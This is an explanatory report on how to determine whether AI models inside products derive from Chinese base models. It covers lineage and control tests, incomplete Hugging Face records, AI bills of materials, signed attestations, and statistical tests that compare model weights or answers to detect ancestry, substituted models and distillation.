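A lineage test assigns a model to the country its base model comes from. The House Homeland Security Committee makes the case for this test by describing how a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". The committee's report also warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If buyers can't find a flaw by testing, a model's ancestry is a reasonable warning sign. A new name or headquarters also doesn't change the result of a lineage test, as long as somebody can identify the base model.

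The report comes from two Republican committee chairmen who want to promote American alternatives, and it treats Chinese origin as a risk in itself. But its point about inheritance doesn't depend on their politics, because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights.

The main objection to the lineage test is that it has no cutoff. A distant descendant of Qwen would still count as Chinese after ten companies had retrained it. The test also treats a downloaded copy in Ireland like a service that a Chinese company runs from Beijing, though Alibaba can't switch off the copy, change it or see the camera's pictures.

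A control test would distinguish the two by identifying which company can alter the model or read its data, and which government can give that company orders. Lawyers and officials already know how to investigate ownership, and both the GSA redraft and the November export rule rely on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identified legal person, which would at least give investigators a starting point. But owners can hide behind shell companies, as some traders in Congolese minerals do, and the camera would pass a control test without anyone examining its Chinese base model.

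Control is a better test than lineage for sanctions and data security, but lineage is better for hidden flaws. A government worried about both kinds of risk could ask importers to declare the base model and its developer, every company that modified the weights, and the host and its owner. The camera's declaration would list China, the United States and Ireland. Legislators would still have to decide which of those entries was enough to ban the camera from sale.

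## What published records show about the AI in products

An importer can declare who developed a model only if the developers left a record. For open-weight models, most of the public record is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. In March 2026 it held about 2.75 million models, and about three-quarters had no usable entry for the model they came from. Records are usually even sparser when a programmer builds a model into an application.

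### The parent-model field

Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model. The card can include a field called "base_model" for the name of the model it was derived from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen can name Qwen there, leave the field blank, or name another model.

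*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined every model on the site and found usable parent data for 25.8%. A blank field is correct for a model trained from scratch, but such models explain very little of the gap, because the researchers class 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned versions of others. Popular models have better records, but 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth still had no parent data, compared with more than 88% of the least-downloaded two-fifths.

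An investigator can identify some of the missing parent models by reading model cards. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on about 2,000 derived models after the structured field naming the parent had been removed. A program would score 1 if it always ranked the true parent first. One that used only the links between models scored 0.55, and one that first looked for model names in the card's text scored 0.83. But all the models tested had documented parents. Cards for other models are probably less helpful, and a third of all models had no card in 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

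Wrong entries seem much rarer than blank ones. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their declared parents and found that two appeared unrelated to them. A handful of others were closer to a different model than to their declared parent. If the 101 were a random sample, the share of models with an unrelated declared parent could be from under 1% to about 7%.

Many errors are probably innocent. Users copy the data block from another model's page, or upload someone else's model again without its history. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that some models are even listed as their own parent. A low error rate among declared parents is weak evidence that concealment is rare, because a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank.

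### Following models into applications

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced models from their training datasets to the applications that use them, to study licensing. Popular licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone reuse a model, but whoever passes it on must include the license text and the copyright notice. The notice names the rights holder, so a buyer could also use it to learn whose model is inside a product.

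The researchers started with all 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept those that at least one user had "liked", added their declared ancestors, and looked for models they could link to a training dataset. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share source code, for Python files that named each model, and checked that the code loaded it. After dropping projects that no GitHub user had starred, they had 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. The chains covered 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

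Most models were not part of any chain, partly because only 7.1% of those on the site declare any training dataset. In chains that used these permissive licenses throughout, 2.3% of the datasets, 3.2% of the models and about 74% of the applications included both the license text and a copyright notice. Large companies did no better than hobbyists at this. Only 7 of 462 datasets and models from 15 leading organizations included both.

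Jewitt and colleagues then took the few datasets and models with complete paperwork and checked whether developers who used them kept their notices. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (28%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Attribution therefore mostly disappears when a programmer puts a model into an application, even if the model's developer supplied complete paperwork.

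This loss matters less to an inspector who can see the source code. The researchers found all 2,104 applications because their code contained the model's name, usually in a line that downloads the model, so an inspector could have read the name there too. A missing notice matters much more to someone who buys a finished camera, because they don't get the source code. The check looked for the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so it would have missed an application that credited the model in other words.

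### How far a flawed model spreads

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* is another test of how well outsiders can trace a model. It looked for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for problems such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the file, and found 3,757 of them in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. Some of these projects had released their code as packages, 185 in total, that other programmers could install without seeing the model's page. The flagged models also appeared in 1,239 web applications hosted by Hugging Face.

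One small text classifier appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 of the web applications, and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives. The warning about the model appeared only on the model's own page. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 code files that used flagged models and found no pattern of checking a model's origin before loading it.

A model mentioned in public code may not be in a product. The model flagged most often, for example, was a tiny one that programmers use to test their software. The count of 419 derivatives is probably much too low, because it relies on the parent-model field, which most uploaders leave blank.

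### What the fuller documentation contains

A model's card often links to a technical paper or other documents with more detail. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, studied how much these documents add. They examined 77 documents on 26 models that write code, looking for evidence on 20 topics, including the licensing of training data, energy use and workers' pay. They used a language model to answer five yes-or-no questions about the evidence for each topic, and compared a sample of its answers with human judgments.

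The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the cards alone and 2.82 when the researchers followed the cards' links. An auditor who reads only the card will therefore underestimate what a developer has disclosed. But some links lead to documents about a different model or version, so an importer could attach the training history of version 1 to a camera that contains version 2.

Higher scores mean more disclosure, not better conduct or more accurate statements. Disclosure on labor was especially poor even with the links, and there was no evidence for most of the models on topics such as wages and working conditions. A government that wanted to apply forced-labor rules to the people who label training data would have very little information to work with.

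### Mapping the companies

Press releases and news reports also show which companies supply each other. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers and collected more than 13,000 public documents about their deals. They used a language model to extract relationships, such as who had invested in a company or supplied it with chips. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organizations. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 fully matched the source, one had a minor error, and the researchers couldn't check the other four.

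The best-connected 10% of companies in the network account for about 80% of the relationships between companies, and about 85% of those involving models. Google has the most connections, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This concentration gives some support to checking AI at a chokepoint, since a regulator could cover a large part of the publicly reported trade by auditing a few dozen companies.

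The figures count reported relationships, not sales or users. Starting with 36 large developers and searching in English also makes those developers look more central. A company that downloads an open-weight model for free has no deal to announce, so the map is weakest for models that never pass through a chokepoint.

### Private copies and closed services

All these studies cover only what people publish. A company can download Qwen, fine-tune it on its own servers and sell the result without uploading anything to Hugging Face. Its source code will normally be private, so a search of GitHub won't show that it uses Qwen. A closed service may not name the model it runs on. Press reports and a House inquiry revealed that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, which public code would probably not have shown.

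The percentages from public repositories don't apply to traded products. Commercial companies may keep better internal records than hobbyists because they have lawyers and worry about being sued, but they also have more to lose by disclosing a supplier. Jewitt and colleagues similarly decline to extrapolate their attribution figures, because developers who publish enough to be traceable may be unusually careful.

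### The accountability horizon

Even a company that wants to know where its AI came from can usually trace it only one or two firms up the supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*.

Suppose a camera maker buys an image-description service from a software firm. The software firm rents the model from a cloud company, which got it from an American developer that had fine-tuned a Chinese model. The camera maker knows the software firm and may know the cloud company, but it probably doesn't know that a Chinese developer is involved. The Chinese developer won't know that its model is in a camera, either.

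Secrecy is one reason. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers mostly keep what they know about risks to themselves to protect commercial confidentiality. A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model may also be able to use the finished model only over the internet, so it can't confirm that the contractor started from the model it asked for. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes this problem and adds that the contractor could later switch to a model with a different ancestry.

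The chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of software that detects a face in a video and then calls another company's service to identify the person. If nobody walks past the camera, the second company isn't part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse when AI agents start other agents to do parts of a task, because the chain can then grow faster than any company can trace it.

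A laptop maker also can't see far up its mineral supply chain, but it can at least send its suppliers the industry's standard questionnaire. AI has no equivalent in general use.

If it did, the answers could be better than they are for tin, because cloud companies have more specific records than smelters and the camera maker's supply chain has only a few companies. But the camera maker would have to ask again whenever a supplier changed the model.

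Cobbe and colleagues suggest making AI providers check who their customers are, as banks do, and legally requiring companies to disclose their arrangements with one another. They acknowledge that customer checks reveal only another step or two of the supply chain. Each company would have to pass on what it had learned from the one before for the whole chain to be visible.

### The AI bill of materials

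Companies could pass this information on in an AI bill of materials, with each company adding its own work to the list it received from its supplier. A simplified entry with invented names for the model in the camera might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | StreetView Captioner 2.1 | Which release is in the product |
| Provider | Maple Vision Inc., United States | Who supplied this version |
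| Parent model | Lotus-7B, version 3, from Lotus Labs, China | Where the weights came from |
| Change | Fine-tuned in May 2026 | How the provider altered the parent |
| Datasets | 200,000 street photographs with captions | What the provider used for fine-tuning |
| License | Apache 2.0 | The conditions for reusing the model |
| Dependencies | The software needed to run the model | Which other products could introduce a flaw |
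| Hash | 9f3a…71c2 | Whether the file is the one described |

The hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file, so, like a digital signature, it reveals any change to the weights. The provider's name is enough to look up where it is headquartered, but a law based on where the model was trained would also need a field for the training location.

Companies mostly write these lists in one of two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Both began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software and now also cover AI. SPDX describes a model and a dataset as separate items and records the relationship between them, for example that a developer trained the model on the dataset. CycloneDX treats a model as a component of a product and can list the earlier models it derives from in a section called "pedigree".

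Software can also act on the list. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, demonstrated a group of servers that blocked a model because its CycloneDX list showed an unacceptable license. The model had a valid signature, so checking the signature alone would have let it through. A company could write a similar rule to block models from certain developers.

The list can't be more accurate or complete than the information used to make it. Xu and colleagues describe a tool that found the technical paper for a model called OLMo 2 but reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. They also cite a study of the gaps in automatically generated lists, which found that in 99% of cases the model card lacked the information or had it in a section the tool didn't use. A generator that copies from Hugging Face will also copy a blank or false parent field.

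### Government work on minimum contents

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, agreed on minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The list covers models, datasets, software, providers, licenses and dependencies, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA releases AI SBOM guidance*. It is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis expects it to help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The agencies wrote it for security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, they accept that a list is "not sufficient" to secure a supply chain unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

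The AI list is meant to supplement the requirements for ordinary software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in other countries updated those requirements in July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced a version from 2021.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products, including cameras, to draw up a software bill of materials. The act applies in full from December 11, 2027 (Trent 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). But the list has to cover only top-level dependencies, the parts the manufacturer included directly, so it could include the American company's model and omit the Chinese model underneath it. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, but the authorities can ask to see it.

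### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act already requires some information to be passed one step down the supply chain. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must cover what the model can and can't do, which tasks it is for, and how to integrate it. It must also list the release date, the license, the number of weights, and the type and origin of the training data. A voluntary code of practice adds a form with a line for any earlier model that the developer modified.

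Cobbe and colleagues warned that an early draft of the Act could make downstream companies responsible for how a model was trained, which those companies could not control. The final text partly addresses this objection by placing the duties related to training on the model's developer.

For most products, however, the information can stop at the company that builds the AI system. If the software firm in the camera example receives the documentation, it generally doesn't have to pass it on to the camera maker unless the system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

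Many open-weight developers don't have to prepare this documentation. The Act exempts a model with a free and open-source license if the developer publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to inform programmers, who can read what the developer has published. For tracing, it means a company can adopt a free model without getting any formal record from its developer. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data.

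### Signed lineage statements

Anyone who handles a bill of materials can edit it, for example by deleting the line that names the parent model. Signed attestations would make this much harder. The Chinese developer would hash its finished weights and sign a statement that it had trained the file with that hash. The American company would then sign a second statement, with both files' hashes, that it had made the new file by fine-tuning the first.

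The camera maker, or a customs agency with access to the file, could check that the file in the camera matches the second hash. It could then follow the statements back to the Chinese developer, a company it had never dealt with. The hashes don't reveal the weights or the training data, but the American company would still have to name its supplier, which it might prefer to keep secret.

Programmers already use two systems of this kind, SLSA and in-toto, to record how a piece of software was built. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that neither can properly represent the ancestry of AI models, because one model may have several parents from different organizations. An auditor can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and check that the result is identical to the signed file. But training involves randomness, so repeating the fine-tuning would produce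 slightly different weights, and the hashes wouldn't match even if the American company had told the truth.

Tracing everything would be an enormous job. The same paper counts 11,508 software packages behind a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI. An origin rule could exclude nearly all of them and require signatures only from companies that trained or altered the model's weights, which for the camera means two companies.

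The American company could still sign a false statement, but its signature would make the lie easier to punish, because the company couldn't blame a supplier or say someone had altered its paperwork. An honest company might be unable to complete the chain, because the developers of most existing models never signed anything and some of those developers may no longer exist. A rule would probably have to accept weaker evidence for older models, which would give dishonest companies a reason to claim theirs were old.

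If the model runs on a server, the camera maker has no file to check. The host could show the maker valid statements for one model and use another to answer the camera's requests, unless secure hardware in the server reports which file the server has loaded.

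## Experiments on identifying a model from its weights or answers

When the records are missing or false, an investigator can test the model itself. Researchers who have a copy of the weights can tell whether two models share an ancestor with very few errors, even after heavy fine-tuning. If they can only ask the model questions, they are usually right, but they miss some derivatives and wrongly identify some unrelated models as derivatives.

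### Comparing two sets of weights

Suppose a security camera stores its model in memory, and an inspector copies the file to find out whether the model descends from Lotus-7B, the invented Chinese model in the sample bill of materials. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The test relies on developers filling a new model with random numbers before training it. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent sets of random numbers. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so the null hypothesis is false for a parent and child.

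Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. Which unit performs which function depends on the random starting weights, so when two models are trained independently, unit 1 of the first is no more likely to resemble unit 1 of the second than to resemble unit 500 of the second. Unit 1 of a fine-tuned copy, however, still resembles unit 1 of its parent.

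The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

where *h* is the number of units and π(i) is the position of unit *i*'s partner. If the partners of five units are in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, r is 1. If they are in positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and r is 0.3. With five units, 0.3 could easily be chance. With 10,000 units, chance alone rarely produces an r above 0.02, so 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

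The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all the layers. Zhu and colleagues proved that these p-values are exact if training treats all the units in a layer alike, as standard methods do. The inspector can therefore choose the false-alarm rate. If the inspector judges two models to be related only when the p-value is below one in a million, about one in a million unrelated pairs will be wrongly judged related.

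Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the same 7-billion-weight design. It found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion word fragments, 37.5% of the amount Meta had originally used. That much further training would probably pass the EU's one-third threshold, so a model's ancestry can remain easy to detect after the law starts treating another company as its provider.

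The first test works only on models with the same design, and it can be defeated by fairly simple changes to the file that don't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that is much harder to fool. It matches up the two models' units twice, using two different measurements of their activity, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. Its p-values are no longer provably exact, but they behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test still detected that models were related after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. They call this a simulation of a "somewhat strong adversary", and a more determined one might still evade the test.

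The second test also works on compressed models. Meta made a 3-billion-weight model by cutting down its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept. A similar comparison found the parts that a hybrid model called StripedHyena shares with the French company Mistral's 7-billion-weight model. Results are harder to interpret when models have been merged by averaging their weights. Averaging usually works only if the models share an ancestor, so a test for common ancestry would probably identify the family but not which of its models were merged.

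Training on the same data doesn't produce a false match. The researchers trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and the tests found no match between them. By the same logic, a distilled model counts as independent of its teacher, because it has its own starting weights.

The tests also can't show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both came from a third. If a Chinese and an American company both fine-tuned Llama, their models would test as related, although neither company used the other's work. An investigator would need release dates or other records to work out how the models are related.

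### Comparing the answers of two models

An inspector usually can't copy a model that runs on a server, but can ask it questions. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same random, unfinished snippets of text and measured how often the first word fragment each produced was the same. They avoided snippets such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish identically.

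Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test needs a baseline. The investigator gives the same snippets to control models that are not ancestors of the tested model. Suppose the camera's model agrees with Lotus-7B on 420 of 1,000 snippets, and with the most similar control model on 310. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million tries. The investigator concludes that the camera's model descends from Lotus-7B only if it agrees with Lotus-7B more often than with every control, by a statistically significant margin.

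Nikolić and colleagues tested this on over 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 snippets, 90% to 95% of the parents the method named were correct, and it caught 80% to 90% of the derivatives. In the larger of their two sets of models, using more snippets caught more derivatives but raised more false alarms.

| Snippets per model | Share of derivatives caught | Share of findings that were correct |
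|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 77% | 92% |

More data normally makes a statistical test more reliable, but here it also makes the test sensitive to weak similarities unrelated to ancestry. For example, two medical models may agree more than average because both learned from medical textbooks.

The choice of control models matters even more. With only four randomly picked controls, the share of correct findings fell to 55% in one set of models and below 10% in the other, which included more specialized models. A general chatbot is a poor control for a model that writes code, because any two coding models' answers will match each other more than they match the chatbot's.

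The test was almost never wrong when the investigator named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching through all possible parents. Laboratory tests of timber also work better when the importer must declare a precise origin. A rule requiring importers to declare a parent model would therefore give inspectors a much easier question to answer.

These results come from fairly small models, with up to 4 billion weights, and from developers who were presumably not trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate disguise, which they expect would weaken the test. Very heavy fine-tuning could also weaken the test, which depends on the child model still behaving like its parent.

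### Searching through many possible parents

Investigators often won't suspect a particular restricted model, so they will have to compare the model they are testing with every one on a list. If each comparison has a 2% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, comparing an unrelated model with 50 restricted models will produce at least one false match 64% of the time.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that several existing methods increasingly flagged unrelated models as ancestors as the list of candidates grew. Their method checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the tested model compared with the rest. If so, it removes the closest one and repeats the check until no candidate stands out. The removed models make up the list of likely ancestors.

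When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. But the method needed 15,000 to 70,000 prompts to reach full accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 3 billion weights. On a large commercial service, that many queries could be expensive and might well attract the host's attention.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that gives exact p-values from a model's answers alone, but it relies on knowing the order in which the original developer fed documents to its model during training. The developer would have to run the test itself or share part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. A developer that suspects someone has copied its model might gladly do so, but a Chinese developer has much less reason to help a foreign customs agency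 block products that use its models.

### Naming a model from its style

Researchers can train a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories from labeled examples, on replies from known models and then have it guess which model wrote a new reply. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports at least 87.3% accuracy in choosing among models from different families, and up to 99% for many pairs. Within a single family, accuracy fell to 59.8%. This lower accuracy matters less for an origin rule, because models in a family usually have the same developer.

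The classifier also distinguished a base version of Qwen from its chat version 96.8% of the time, which suggests that further training changes a model's style a lot. A classifier trained to recognize only the original Qwen might therefore miss a version that an American company had fine-tuned to describe camera images.

Accuracy also falls when a person wrote most of the text. *Beyond Via* (2026) trained classifiers on scientific abstracts that language models had polished. The classifiers picked the right model 80% to 90% of the time from two candidates, but only about 60% from four. They also fairly often mistook human writing for a model's.

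A simple classifier must pick one of the models in its training examples. If the camera contains a different model, the classifier will still name the closest match, and an inspector may not realize that the correct model wasn't an option.

### Whether a paid service runs the model it advertises

If a camera maker pays a cloud company to run Llama, the cloud company could save money by running something cheaper instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting this substitution as a two-sample test. The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is as likely to come from the service as from the trusted copy.

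The auditor lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same word fragment. The test statistic is

D = (average matches within the service's answers) + (average matches within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

If the service runs the advertised model, its answers should match the trusted ones about as well as they match each other, and D should be near zero. If two answers from the same source match in 20 places on average, but answers from different sources match in only 14, D is 12. To check whether 12 is unusually large, the auditor can repeatedly split all the answers into two random groups and count how often D is at least 12.

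With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected fine-tuned versions more than half the time, even after very light fine-tuning. It detected every swap between model families, but only about 75% of swaps within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

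A difference doesn't prove that the host has swapped the model, because compression can also cause one. Under an origin rule, a compressed Llama is still Llama, so many of these differences would be false leads. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. The test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually closer to 5%, and differences in the software that runs a model could make an honest service look dishonest.

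In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited resellers that offer cheap or unauthorized access to well-known models. They tested 24 connections to particular models from three resellers with a fingerprint check, in which a program compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. Two of the three connections sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one sold as the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat most resembled Google's Gemma. A reseller's label is therefore poor evidence of whether a model is American or Chinese.

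The researchers also measured the error rates of both tests on six services they had set up themselves, three that ran the advertised model and three that swapped in another. The fingerprint check wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. The two-sample test wrongly flagged them 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the swaps. These error rates are much too low to explain 11 failures out of 24. It is less certain which models were substituted. The supposed GPT-5 answers matched GLM-4 fairly loosely, so they may have come from a model outside the reference library.

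A dishonest host could also swap only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that measures how surprising each answer is to the advertised model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest host might use settings that make every answer slightly more random, which shifts all the scores together. The test adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A few such answers are normal, but too many suggest that another model wrote some of them.

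On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 questions, its detection rate for hosts that swapped 10% of their answers was at least 69% in 13 of 16 experiments. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a specialized chip. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', detected none of the 10% swaps in the experiments where the researchers compared them.

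Swaps between two versions of Qwen were the hardest to detect. In one experiment, the test never detected the swap when an older version wrote 10% of the answers. But when a Chinese model wrote 10% of the answers from a service that was supposed to run Google's Gemma, the test detected it at least 99% of the time. Swaps between models from different countries, which matter most for an origin rule, are therefore among the easier ones to detect.

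The test requires the advertised model's weights, so an auditor can't use it on a service that claims to run a closed model. Agents also need a different approach, because they do much of their work through actions. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the two-sample test to compare which tools an agent chooses when it gets the same task repeatedly.

A dishonest host may also prepare for the audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks as a stronger one. Even a genuine pass shows only which model the host was using during the audit.

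### Finding a distilled model's teacher

Distillation leaves no copied weights to compare, but the student may still show traces of the teacher's writing style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide to the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns and adjectives, carried over better.

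Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They scored how well the student could predict text from each possible teacher, then subtracted the earlier version's score on the same text. If the student had improved most on DeepSeek's text, DeepSeek was probably the teacher. The subtraction corrects for teachers whose text is easy for any model to predict.

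The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers distilled themselves. It also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven publicly released models that developers had openly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The signal was clear after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

Deciding whether a model had a teacher at all was harder. The method was right 82.9% of the time when the researchers set its threshold using other students of the same teachers. Accuracy fell to 60.5% when the teacher was new to the method, and guessing would score 50%. In five of 19 such cases, the method also named a false teacher after the researchers removed the real one from the list.

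Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but closed services often show only the answer or a summary. When Rawat and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from the comparison text, leaving only its answers, the method failed to identify DeepSeek-R1 as any student's teacher. Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy, to 50% in one experiment.

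An investigator also needs access to the probability the student assigns to each word, and an earlier version of the student, which a developer with something to hide may not provide. The experiments assumed one teacher, but a real developer may use several. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting such copying, but the paper reports limits that make its method less useful to OpenAI than the headline accuracy suggests. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) considers the situation a customs laboratory is most likely to face, in which it has the student's weights but not the teacher's.

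### Marks that developers plant

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a developer can make its model easier to recognize by putting a distinctive pattern in the weights or by training the model to give its name and version when asked. Developers can also watermark a model's text by slightly favoring certain words according to a secret key. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the preference in a long enough passage.

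A student that trains on watermarked text may learn the same preference. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on students of many designs, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. In an experiment with four teachers, the test detected 96% to 100% of students at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In another, at a stricter rate of 0.1%, it detected 45% of students, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. Watermarks therefore seem more promising than natural style for detecting distillation, provided the teacher's developer added one before the copying began.

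Rawat and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both point out that later training can weaken or erase a watermark that a student model has picked up. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also forge watermarks on AI-generated content. If governments let certified models through based on a watermark, a forger would have a reason to put the same watermark on a banned model.

The bigger difficulty is getting developers to cooperate. A company that wants to protect its model from copying has good reason to mark it and keep the key, but a developer whose models face an import ban would gain nothing by making them easier to find.

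### When most products are innocent

If few products break the rule, most of those flagged may comply with it, as with the timber tests. For example, customs officers might check 10,000 products with a test that catches 90% of restricted models and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. These rates are invented, but they are within the range of the better tests based on answers.

| | 5% of products contain a restricted model | 0.5% do |
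|---|---|---|
| Products with a restricted model | 500 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 450 | 45 |
| Flagged wrongly | 190 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 18% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has far fewer restricted models. If officers seized everything the test flagged, more than four out of five seizures in that column would be mistakes.

A stricter threshold can raise the share of flags that are correct. In the second column, a test that caught only 45% of restricted models but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of permitted ones would flag about 23 products correctly and 10 wrongly. Around 69% of its flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the restricted models. Running the 90% test again on the products it flagged would raise the share to about 91% if its errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a model unusual enough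 to be misclassified once is likely to be misclassified again.

Rare offenses are much less of a problem for tests on weights. Comparing 10,000 products with 1,000 restricted models takes 10 million comparisons, which would be very unlikely to produce any false alarms at a threshold of one in a trillion. The related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would easily have met that threshold. Officers could therefore demand the weights when a product's answers look suspicious, and base the final decision on the weights.

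### Proving which model a server ran

The tests so far look for signs of a model that the host may be hiding. An honest host could instead prove which model it is running. One way is remote attestation, which uses a chip with a protected area that the server's owner can't secretly alter. The chip calculates the hash of the software and weights in that area and signs a report with a key that its manufacturer installed. The camera maker checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the developer's signed statement.

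The report has to cover the answers as well as the file, because the host could otherwise load the approved model on the secure chip and let a cheaper one on another machine answer the camera's requests. To prevent this, the camera can send its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so only the approved software can read and answer them.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluates this kind of hardware as a remedy for swapped models. The hardware mostly adds encryption and checking, because the model itself runs as usual. But the host needs suitable chips and has to agree to use them, and the camera maker has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If someone breaks the chip's protection, the signed reports are worthless. The hash also identifies only the file, so if the American company fine-tuned a Chinese model without recording it, the chip would report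 the correct hash of the new file, and the camera maker would learn nothing about the model's ancestry.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can then prove that those weights produce that answer to the camera's request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so a developer could keep its model secret.

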